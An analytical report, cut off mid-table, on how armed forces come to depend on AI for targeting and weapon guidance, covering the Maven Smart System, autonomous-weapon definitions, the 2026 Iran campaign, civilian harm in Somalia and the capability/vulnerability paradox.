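# How dependence on AI in weapons creates new ways to fail

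## What it means to depend on AI in a weapon system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets in sensor data, to propose which ones to strike and with what, and to steer some weapons over the last stretch of their flight. Most of this software relies on machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from large numbers of examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. The US Department of Defense counted 378 uses of AI across all its activities in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the UK among the countries where AI has become integral to targeting.

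A force depends on AI once a useful aid has become something it cannot fight without. That point differs from task to task, because AI does several separate jobs between the first sighting of a target and the explosion.

### The kill chain

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps practised all these steps in exercises, from simulations up to live fire. In a large headquarters, the specialists who do this work include a lawyer and a "weaponeer", who matches targets with munitions, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*.

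| Step | What people do | Where AI can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Collect video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals | Automatic target recognition: software detects and classifies possible targets in the data |
| Identify and locate | Establish what the object is and exactly where it stands | Data fusion: software links reports from different sensors about the same object |
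| Validate and rank | Remove schools and other protected sites, check the law, put the rest in order | Target ranking by type or importance |
| Choose a weapon | Match the target with a munition and a unit that can deliver it | Recommendation software compares time to strike, distance and fuel |
| Strike | Approve the attack and carry it out | Navigation to the area, then terminal guidance, which holds the weapon on its target in the final approach |
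| Assess | Examine the damage and decide whether to strike again | Software sorts damage reports and updates the target list |

Use of AI along this chain is uneven. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), American commanders plan air strikes in a 72-hour cycle. It takes that long because planners must match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft, and the aircraft to a crew, escorts and refuelling tankers. Recently, they have built the target list largely in Excel and PowerPoint. None of the newer Air Force tools that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found in open sources manages the whole cycle with AI.

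Some automation in weapon systems is much older than machine learning. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched on that mode. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles navigated by matching the ground beneath them to stored terrain maps. No pilot could take over if the match failed, so the missile depended completely on its software for navigation.

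### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to approve. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such systems from AI inside weapons because a criticism of one often does not apply to the other. A person at headquarters can reject a bad recommendation before anyone acts on it, but a drone that has lost its radio link can act on a bad classification without a person's approval.

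The most widely quoted definitions of autonomy in weapons come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let a person step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

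Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify objects, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide itself in, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example where this is hard to apply. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

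The same hardware can also operate with or without a human deciding on each target. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence reported in use in February 2025, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Israel's Harpy has been able to seek out and destroy radar emitters on its own since the early 1990s.

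American policy requires that autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and some systems need senior review. It does not ban these weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that Pentagon policy had never used that phrase. The British wording is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. President Trump has ordered a revision of the American directive, due by early September 2026 according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text.

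Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, that leaves out targeting software, which fires nothing itself, however much it influences what weapons hit. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would cover weapon systems that use AI to prioritise or recommend targets, though it leaves open whether a stand-alone planning program counts as part of a weapon system. The bill would also change the definition of an autonomous weapon to one that could "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Read literally, the "or" means that any one of these abilities would be enough, so the definition would include many weapons that the Pentagon now calls semi-autonomous.

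None of these categories measures dependence. A force might easily do without an autonomous weapon it owns, but be unable to run a campaign without a program that the directive does not cover.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented program of that kind is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first by sorting drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data-integration company, then became the main industry partner. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

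Maven takes in drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS's industry contacts say the number is now much higher. Users see friendly forces and possible targets on a single map. Before Maven, analysts moved between disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalled that analysts then spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it.

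The computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in images, scan live video and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a box, see which aircraft or artillery units are near enough to strike, and compare them by time, distance and fuel. A separate algorithm proposes and ranks these options. Once a person approves, Maven can send the target data and the order to fire directly to an artillery unit's command system, without anyone retyping it.

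Palantir later added a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary English. It has used Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, although the Pentagon moved in 2026 to replace Claude after a contract dispute. Accounts of what the model does differ. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists by category, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists after a strike, all within minutes. According to Defense One, Claude does not recommend targets directly and works more as an interface that coordinates the other modules. A former technical chief of the programme, cited by CSIS, describes a role between these two, in which language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, draft courses of action and find patterns across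 thousands of detections made by the vision models.

Defense One concludes that Claude is an add-on rather than a necessary part, since Maven could fuse data and assess damage before it had a language model. This is a good argument that Maven can perform those functions without Claude, but it is less convincing about pace. Staff who have come to plan at the speed of the newer tool may not be able to keep to their own timetable with the older ones.

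People still validate the labels, choose the target, pick the weapon and order the strike. The bombing of a school in Minab on the first day of the war has made it urgent to establish whether they have the time and information to do this well.

### Reliance, dependence and fallback

A weapon system is effective to the extent that it achieves its intended military result in actual use without unintended harm. A force relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output in place of work that people or other equipment would otherwise do. Reliance becomes dependence when the force can no longer do the task acceptably without the system. The fallback is the people, skills and other equipment that can take over when the AI is wrong or unavailable. A force with a working fallback may use an AI system often without depending on it.

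A vulnerability is a weakness that an opponent, an accident or a change of conditions can turn into a loss. A failure mode is a distinct way a system can stop doing what its users intend. If a headquarters receives all its video over one link, that link is a vulnerability, and a jammed link is a failure mode. The Pentagon defines failure broadly to include coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and poor interaction between operator and machine.

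What counts as doing a task "acceptably" depends on the standard a force sets. Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, counting the targets they reject. For a cell of 20 people, that allows 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. No staff working by hand could meet that standard, so a force that adopts it comes to depend on the software even if nobody has forgotten the older method. The same could happen with the air tasking cycle. If commanders used AI to cut the cycle from 72 hours to 24 and then planned their campaigns around 24, they would still have the spreadsheets, but these would be too slow to help.

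### Three stages of reliance

Reliance on AI for a task, such as identifying a vehicle from drone video, tends to deepen in three stages. The system is first an optional aid, then the normal method, and finally the only workable method.

While the software is still an optional aid, an analyst watches the road on a screen and the software draws a yellow box around a truck. The analyst zooms in, compares the truck's shape with known enemy vehicles and decides what it is. The analyst keeps watching whether or not boxes appear, so if the model misses a second truck under some trees, the analyst may still see it. The XVIII Airborne Corps was at this stage in August 2020, when it first tried Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test "did not go especially well", but this did the corps little harm because its established way of finding targets did not depend on Maven.

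Once analysts normally use the software, they start from the boxes it draws. There are now more video feeds than people, and footage without a box mostly goes unwatched. Analysts can still catch a false alarm because somebody looks at every box, but nobody looks again for the truck under the trees that the software missed. The same people can go back to raw video if they have to, covering fewer roads more slowly. They can also tell when the model is doing badly. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm's performance dropped as the weather changed, and who worked with the developers to improve it. Maven was central to the corps's targeting by 2022. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the US military was using it in every combatant command, its top-level regional and functional headquarters.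 The Pentagon had also decided by then to give it long-term funding.

A force can reach the last stage by losing people. In exercises, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If an army then removes the other posts, or trains new analysts only to approve the boxes the software draws, nobody will be able to identify vehicles from raw video at the required rate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders impressed by the software may underestimate how many people are needed for sound judgement, and so leave their forces less resilient when it fails.

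A force can also come to depend on AI by collecting more data than people could ever examine. An executive of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. Keeping up by eye would therefore take some 31,000 analysts. In this case, the force has no earlier skill to recover. Before Maven, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody looked at the footage, and without the models a force would go back to that. It could cope only if its plans allowed for some roads going unwatched, rather than assuming that a person or a model was checking every one.

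Public sources do not establish whether American headquarters have reached this last stage. Licences and user numbers show that Maven is standard equipment, but only an exercise with it switched off would reveal whether headquarters can still meet the timetable that commanders now expect.

A weapon can go from being assisted by AI to depending on it in a second. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the targets on their screens, but according to Just Security each drone carried enough AI to correct its course after losing the pilot's signal. While the link holds, the pilot can fly the drone with the software's help. If jamming cuts the link, the pilot can no longer take over, and the drone either completes the attack using its own software or misses.

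## What AI has added to military effectiveness

When people say that AI has made a force more effective, they may mean that it works faster, handles more targets, hits with more of its weapons, or gets a better result. These are separate measures, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time from finding a target to striking it, or from an order to a finished plan | Whether the target or the plan was a good one |
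| Number of targets | Targets that a staff processes, or that a force strikes, in a given time | Whether they mattered, and how many were mistakes |
| Hits per weapon | Share of launched weapons that strike the chosen object | Whether the object was what the attacker believed it to be |
| Military and civilian result | What the enemy can no longer do, who died, and whether the war aim came closer | What would have happened without AI |

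Military effectiveness depends on results, and speed, numbers and hits are only means to them that can improve when the results do not. For example, a headquarters might approve 100 targets a day and misidentify 10 of them. If new software lets it approve 1,000 a day and halves the error rate to 5 percent, the staff becomes faster and more accurate but approves 50 wrong targets a day instead of 10. Its weapons may hit all 50 precisely. Whether the campaign benefits depends on the value of the other 950 targets.

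### Speed and the number of targets

Most public figures on tempo come from Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran in 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the first day's total of roughly 1,000 targets at more than twice the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Pentagon data, the campaign carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

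These numbers do not all count the same thing. Kane and Chaudhry refer to targets that Central Command generated on the first day, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) refers to targets struck in a joint American and Israeli attack. The Pentagon describes the 13,000 as strikes, but Klare describes them as targets, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. A large target can take several strikes, so the number of strikes should differ from the number of targets.

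It is also unclear how much of the pace is due to AI. Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that Pentagon users consumed 20 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. These figures are good evidence of heavy use, but they don't show what the same staff, aircraft and munitions would have managed without Maven. Preparation may also explain some of the pace, because an attacker who picks the date of a war can draw up much of the first day's target list beforehand.

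Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose account GZERO Media (2026) reports. The second figure is the highest in circulation, and it measures capacity. At that rate, Maven would have needed less than three days to process as many targets as there were strikes in the whole 38-day campaign. Staff reject some of the targets they process, so the processing and strike rates are not strictly comparable. But the gap is wide, which suggests that aircraft, crews, munitions and the supply of worthwhile targets limited the pace of strikes for most of the campaign, and that even faster processing would have added little.

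The best-known figure for labour saved comes from the Army, which compares a 20-person Maven cell in exercises with the 2,000 staff used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Tech Brew reports that the same ratio "apparently" applied in the Iran war. Maven very likely does save some labour. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). But the hundredfold reduction should not be credited to AI alone, because the Army is comparing an exercise with an invasion, and it also gained better networks, sensors and digital maps in the years between them.

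According to Tech Brew, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces said that one of the AI systems it used in Gaza could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously. That is roughly 700 times as many, but the figures don't measure how many of the targets were worth attacking.

### Hits per weapon

Maven can help more weapons hit their targets by supplying better coordinates, but it does not steer the weapons. AI has a more direct effect in terminal guidance, where it steers the weapon on its final approach. Jamming, a hill or a building can cut a small drone's radio link in the last few hundred metres, so the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. Software on board then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone into the target.

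The gain therefore depends on how often jamming breaks the pilot's link. The software can turn a probable miss into a probable hit where the link usually fails, but a skilled pilot may do just as well by hand where it holds.

The hit rate also depends on which drones one counts. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, and 40 break down or lose their way before getting near a target. Pilots flying the other 60 by hand would score 20 hits, and with terminal guidance they would score 45. The hit rate would rise from 20 to 45 percent of launches, or from 33 to 75 percent of final approaches, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise either pair of numbers.

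A convincing measure of how much AI guidance improves hit rates would require one unit to fly the same drone with and without it, against similar targets and jamming, and count every launch. No such trial from Ukraine appears to be public. This is a serious gap because Ukraine has so much combat experience with these weapons and hit rates are the most natural argument for putting AI in them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which draws partly on interviews with members of the Ukrainian armed forces, finds that drone autonomy is improving but still requires significant involvement from pilots.

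In a two-week exercise, Ukrainian drone crews disabled a US armoured brigade so quickly that the organisers had to bring "destroyed" equipment back into play, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drones disabled US armor brigade in simulated warfare* (August 2026). This is strong evidence that drones are effective in practised hands, but on its own it doesn't show how much of the result was due to AI rather than the crews' skill or the brigade's lack of practice against drones.

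Better guidance holds a drone on whatever the operator or the software has marked, so it also makes the drone more likely to hit the wrong thing when the mark is wrong. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports the view of a Ukrainian drone developer, who saw the Minab school strike as an example of a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

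### Project Convergence 2026

The US Army tried many of these tools together in July 2026 at Project Convergence, its annual technology exercise. Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand spent ten days at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert testing more than 90 technologies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. The technologies included Next Generation Command and Control, which Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes as a new battlefield network that brings together over 40 applications.

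In October, The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military's new drones and communications had fallen short. 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a long Chinese account of that report, reports that in temperatures of about 43°C, servers overheated and batteries ran flat and would not recharge. Soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in iced water over failing antennas. To save power and avoid losing drones, they flew them only at limited times, for at most half their endurance, and without full autonomy or AI assistance. One crew took 10 minutes to get a drone into the air, while Ukrainian soldiers can launch one of similar size in under a minute. Five small drones had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior officers had entered the same airspace.

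DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), written after four days at the exercise, reports more mixed results. Some drones could track a target automatically, and swarm software let one operator fly three at once. A platoon reduced to one armoured vehicle and a few soldiers on foot set up a drone in a corner of the valley and destroyed enemy vehicles as they passed, without exposing itself. Soldiers could see further, and scouts had to leave their vehicles less often.

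The same soldiers described how much it took to get that benefit:

- **Heat:** The Bolt-M, an attack drone from Anduril, overheated if it hovered for long. The company lists its range at more than 12 miles, but one operator had flown it less than half that far, partly because the division was sharing its airspace.
- **Links:** Ridges blocked signals, and the simulated enemy's jammers disrupted the video until pilots flew higher. Scouts sometimes had to carry an antenna up a hill to reconnect, which could give away their position.
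- **Weight:** One team set out for an observation post with 11 batteries for a single drone, arrived exhausted, and afterwards took two.
- **Network:** Anduril said that the Bolt-M was connected to the new command network. None of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said that the drones they tested were on it.

Some of these problems have little to do with the equipment. The maker of the drone that took 10 minutes to launch said three minutes was normal, untrained crews or another company's radio parts could cause delays, and the drones at the exercise were more than three years old. Another manufacturer complained that soldiers had received very little training. The Army had kept the companies out of the training area so that troops would have to manage without contractors, which is closer to how they would fight. A spokesperson said the exercise was meant to let selected units try out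 drones, not to fill the sky with autonomous weapons, and the Army's senior leaders called it a success. Heat and flat batteries were also familiar problems for units that train with large numbers of drones at Fort Irwin. DroneXL (2026) reports that at an exercise there the previous September, a commander in the 82nd Airborne Division wanted 42 drones in the air at once but got four.

Planning improved more clearly. New data-sharing technology let Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, who commanded the reconnaissance squadron, plan a mission and pass on the orders in a third of the usual time. The Army also brought an experimental planning program, COA-GPT, which could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). That speed is a goal for the program, while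 Scott's time saving is one officer's experience.

Many of the drones in the exercise flew without AI assistance, so it is weak evidence of how well AI recognises or follows targets. It is better evidence that the Army could not yet get AI-equipped weapons to work reliably where its soldiers needed them.

### The military result in Iran

The Americans used AI heavily in Iran, but the military result was still poor. O'Connor reports that almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. The first day's strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son had taken over. Steckler concludes that AI systems significantly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes without bringing strategic success.

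Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argues that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value military targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes will win the war. Defense One reports that the war also showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations over a 90-day horizon.

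Judging Maven by the outcome of the war alone would be unfair. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their designers had programmed them to do. The war showed that fast targeting is not enough to win, since even good targeting cannot rescue a bad strategy. But the same strategy might have gone worse with slower targeting.

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the US Air Force's special operations command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" during the Epic Fury campaign (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). Saving aircraft is a real military gain, but checking the claim would require comparing losses on similar missions with and without the tool.

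The effect on civilians is in dispute. The White House said all the targets were legitimate, but The New York Times and others documented the destruction of civilian facilities. Klare notes that critics blamed this on overreliance on AI.

### Civilian harm in Somalia

Maven's supporters argue that it makes strikes more precise and so spares civilians. Palantir says that its technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) checks that claim against the records of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes and has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. According to Manson, Maven's image-recognition models reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017. The analysis, which The Intercept also published in November 2026, compares the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after.

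Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis, gives the figures in the first three rows below. The last row follows from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
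| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more deaths per strike. A force could therefore kill many more civilians just by carrying out more strikes, even if it became no less precise.

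The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). With so few cases, a difference of this size could arise by chance.

The rules for strikes also changed at about the same time, which is a more serious difficulty. Under President Obama, American forces in Somalia needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In March 2017, President Trump loosened that standard by declaring part of the country an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this had made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules were in force for only about the last nine months of the "before" period but for all of the "after" period, so one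 would expect more strikes and deaths in the later period even if Maven had no effect.

Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules, would help show what difference it made. Outsiders cannot do this because the Pentagon has classified which strikes used it. Shabibi concedes that without that information it is "nigh impossible" to reach significant conclusions about AI's role.

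Counts of civilian deaths in Somalia also differ. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 since 2007, using only reports that it rates as fair or that US forces have confirmed. Shabibi's newer analysis counts 104 deaths in two periods, more than Airwars' minimum, so it appears to include weaker reports. New America, a Washington policy institute, counted 6 to 31 civilians killed in 219 strikes during Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019, but acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for the whole year.

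Detecting a vehicle is a poor guide to whether a strike on it succeeds, because that depends on who is inside. During the October 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, the Maven software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

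Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate in Somalia, which leaves Palantir's claim unsupported there. The data cannot show that Maven increased harm either. They also concern an early version, whose models often failed to recognise objects in unfamiliar terrain, so they are a poor guide to the system American forces used in Iran.

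### Which measures have good evidence

The evidence that AI has helped is strongest for speed and the number of targets. Exercises, combat figures and users' accounts all point to large gains, although nobody has published a comparison that isolates AI's share. There is good reason to expect terminal guidance to increase hits per weapon where jamming is heavy, but there is little public data on how much. There is no good public evidence that AI has improved overall military or civilian outcomes, and the claim that it has made them worse has not been proved.

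This pattern partly reflects what is easy to count. A headquarters can get the number of targets it processed from its own software. Finding out who died in a strike takes an investigation on the ground, and crediting or blaming AI also requires knowing whether the strike used it. The Pentagon knows which strikes used AI and could let independent researchers study that information without publishing the details of each strike. So far it has been slow to produce even evidence that is less sensitive. It set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, but Kane and Chaudhry found in August that it had missed the deadline and made no statement about the projects' status.

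## Why greater capability can bring greater vulnerability

A force that gains speed or accuracy from a technology usually adapts to make the most of it, and may end up weaker than before if an opponent takes the technology away. Jacquelyn Schneider, an American political scientist, called this the capability/vulnerability paradox in CNAS's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a think-tank paper about digital networks in general. She developed the argument in a 2019 article on military revolutions, concluding that the danger is greatest when a force depends heavily on a new capability and adversaries can exploit its weak points.

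The argument has five steps:

1. A technology gives a force an advantage.
2. The force reorganises around it.
3. Older ways of doing the work decay.
4. An opponent can reach the weak point.
5. Both sides then gain from striking first.

A force can become vulnerable even if the last step is wrong, so the claim about first strikes needs evidence of its own.

### From advantage to weak point

CNAS's simplest example is the radar that guides an anti-aircraft missile. Operators of an old analogue set need long training to read its scope, and headquarters can pass them only a few targets. A digital upgrade gives them a clear display, tracks more targets and counters jamming automatically. For the Soviet-designed SA-3 missile, the advertised chance of destroying a target rises from 50 percent to between 72 and 99 percent. But the upgraded radar has software and network connections that an enemy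 can attack, and its crews may no longer understand radar well enough to notice a false picture and override it.

The military advantage of AI is uncertain. Advertised figures are not combat results, and although AI has sped up targeting, it has not been proven to affect the outcome of a war. This is a reason to hesitate before buying the technology. But a force that buys it reorganises around the advantage it expects, and that creates a new weakness even if the actual gain is small.

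US Air Force reconnaissance aircraft once flew home with photographs or recordings for specialists to study. They now send data to a network of processing centres that analyse it almost immediately, and commanders make plans that rely on the results. Without those centres, the aircraft would have to land and upload their data through equipment that cannot handle the volume.

Armed forces, however, change slowly and seldom throw anything away. CNAS conceded in 2016 that few states, if any, depended completely on digital technology. An article from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes the Pentagon as stuck with a mixture of old and new systems. But a force can keep most of its old methods and still depend on software for one essential task. The F-35 fighter's maintenance system, for example, tracks each aircraft's condition and the repairs it needs. A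 US Navy team of hackers broke into it undetected. Without a manual backup, an attack on that system could ground a whole fleet of undamaged aircraft.

Older methods are likely to decay unless a military keeps spending money and time on them. It can keep old equipment and train people to use it. In 2016, the American nuclear command system still ran on floppy disks, which made it inefficient but hard to hack. But maintaining this reserve takes money every year, practising without the network leaves less time to train on the better method, and the reserve looks like waste as long as the newer technology works.

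Later research has most changed the part of the argument about whether an opponent can reach the weak point. CNAS assumed that attackers had the advantage in cyberspace, and judged that no force could combine high capability with low vulnerability using the technology of the time. It cited Israel's 2007 air raid on Syria, when Syria's air defences did not react. Later reports suggested that a cyberattack may have shut them down. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, describes a model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which growing investment in cyber weapons helps attackers at first and defenders later.

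In Schneider's more recent work, a network's vulnerability depends on its shape. According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a network of many small nodes with many paths between them can keep working after losing a large number of nodes, but one built around a few large hubs can collapse after a few attacks. Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian units use at the front, has proved fairly resilient to Russian jamming. New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* attributes this to a software change by SpaceX, which owns Starlink, and to soldiers putting their dishes in holes in the ground to avoid the jamming signals.

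This is a good objection to the claim that digital forces are always fragile, but it is less reassuring about AI, because using machine learning to analyse large amounts of data encourages a force to pool that data in a few places. An enemy may find it hopeless to attack thousands of sensors one by one, but worthwhile to attack the centre that processes their reports.

### When dependence pays

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the fallback matters. Suppose a force scores 100 in combat without AI and 160 with it. When the AI fails, the score falls to F, which measures how well the force can fight on its fallback. If the chance of failure is p, the force's average score with AI is

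160 × (1 − p) + F × p

AI pays off as long as this average is above 100, which is true when

p < 60 / (160 − F)

A force that has kept its staff and skills might have an F of 90, a little below its old score because switching methods takes time. It gains from AI if the chance of failure is below 60/70, or about 86 percent. Once it has lost them, F might be 40, and the limit falls to 60/120, or 50 percent.

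Losing the fallback also makes the decision to depend on AI hard to reverse. At a 60 percent chance of failure, the force with an F of 40 averages 88, which is worse than the 100 it scored before it had AI. But switching the AI off would now leave it with only 40. The force is therefore better off keeping the AI, at least until it has rebuilt the older method, even though it would have done better never to depend on AI.

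Both limits are high, so under the model AI seems worth using even when it is quite unreliable. That conclusion is reasonable if failures are random, like engine breakdowns, but wrong if an opponent can choose when they happen.

Suppose a force scores 100 without AI, 160 on days when its AI works, and F on days when its AI fails. If F is 40 and the AI fails on 10 days of a 100-day war, the average score is 148, well above the score without AI. But if the enemy causes all 10 failures during its main offensive, and those days count for half the outcome of the war, the weighted score is half of 160 plus half of 40, or 100. The force then gains nothing from AI, even though the AI worked on 90 days. If F were 90, the weighted score would be 125.

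An opponent has good reason to save a method of attack for a crisis, because using it gives the other side a chance to find a remedy. Years of reliable service are therefore weak evidence that a system will work in a crisis, since they may only mean that nobody has yet had a reason to attack it.

A force also needs to beat a particular enemy, and a high average does not guarantee that. If the side with the higher score wins, the same numbers lead to different advice for strong and weak forces:

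| Force | Score when AI works | Score when AI fails | Against an enemy scoring 80 | Against an enemy scoring 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopted AI | 100 | 100 | Always wins | Always loses |
| Adopted AI, kept its fallback | 160 | 90 | Always wins | Wins if the AI works |
| Adopted AI, lost its fallback | 160 | 40 | Loses if the AI fails | Wins if the AI works |

A force that would otherwise lose can sensibly gamble on technology that might fail, but one that would win anyway risks the most by giving up its fallback. Ukraine, facing a larger army, has been closer to the first position, and the United States has been closer to the second in most of its recent wars.

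### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

The best public record of an opponent taking away a technological advantage concerns weapons guided by the Global Positioning System (GPS). These weapons do not use AI, but the record shows how quickly an enemy can adapt. A GPS receiver calculates its position from timing signals sent by satellites. An enemy can jam the receiver with noise or spoof it with false signals.

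Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates entered before firing. A confidential Ukrainian report seen by The New York Times covers nearly 3,000 of these shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. According to Kyiv Post, the hit rate in the report fell from 55 percent in January to 6 percent in August. The Washington Post, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, described a similar fall, from over 50 percent to under 10. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system is only about 2* (2024) quotes Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute telling the US Congress that the rate fell from 70 percent to 6 percent after six weeks. All three accounts put the final rate below 10 percent, but they differ on the initial rate and the speed of the decline.

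The exact hit rates are uncertain because Ukrainian crews fired far fewer shells in the later months, and observers did not see where many of them landed. The reported costs are also not quite consistent with the hit rates. Kyiv Post reports that the cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, when only one shell in 19 was hitting. That implies about $100,000 a shell, so a 55 percent hit rate would mean about $180,000 a hit, not $300,000.

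Other American weapons also lost accuracy, though some did much better than Excalibur:

| Weapon | What happened in Ukraine |
|---|---|
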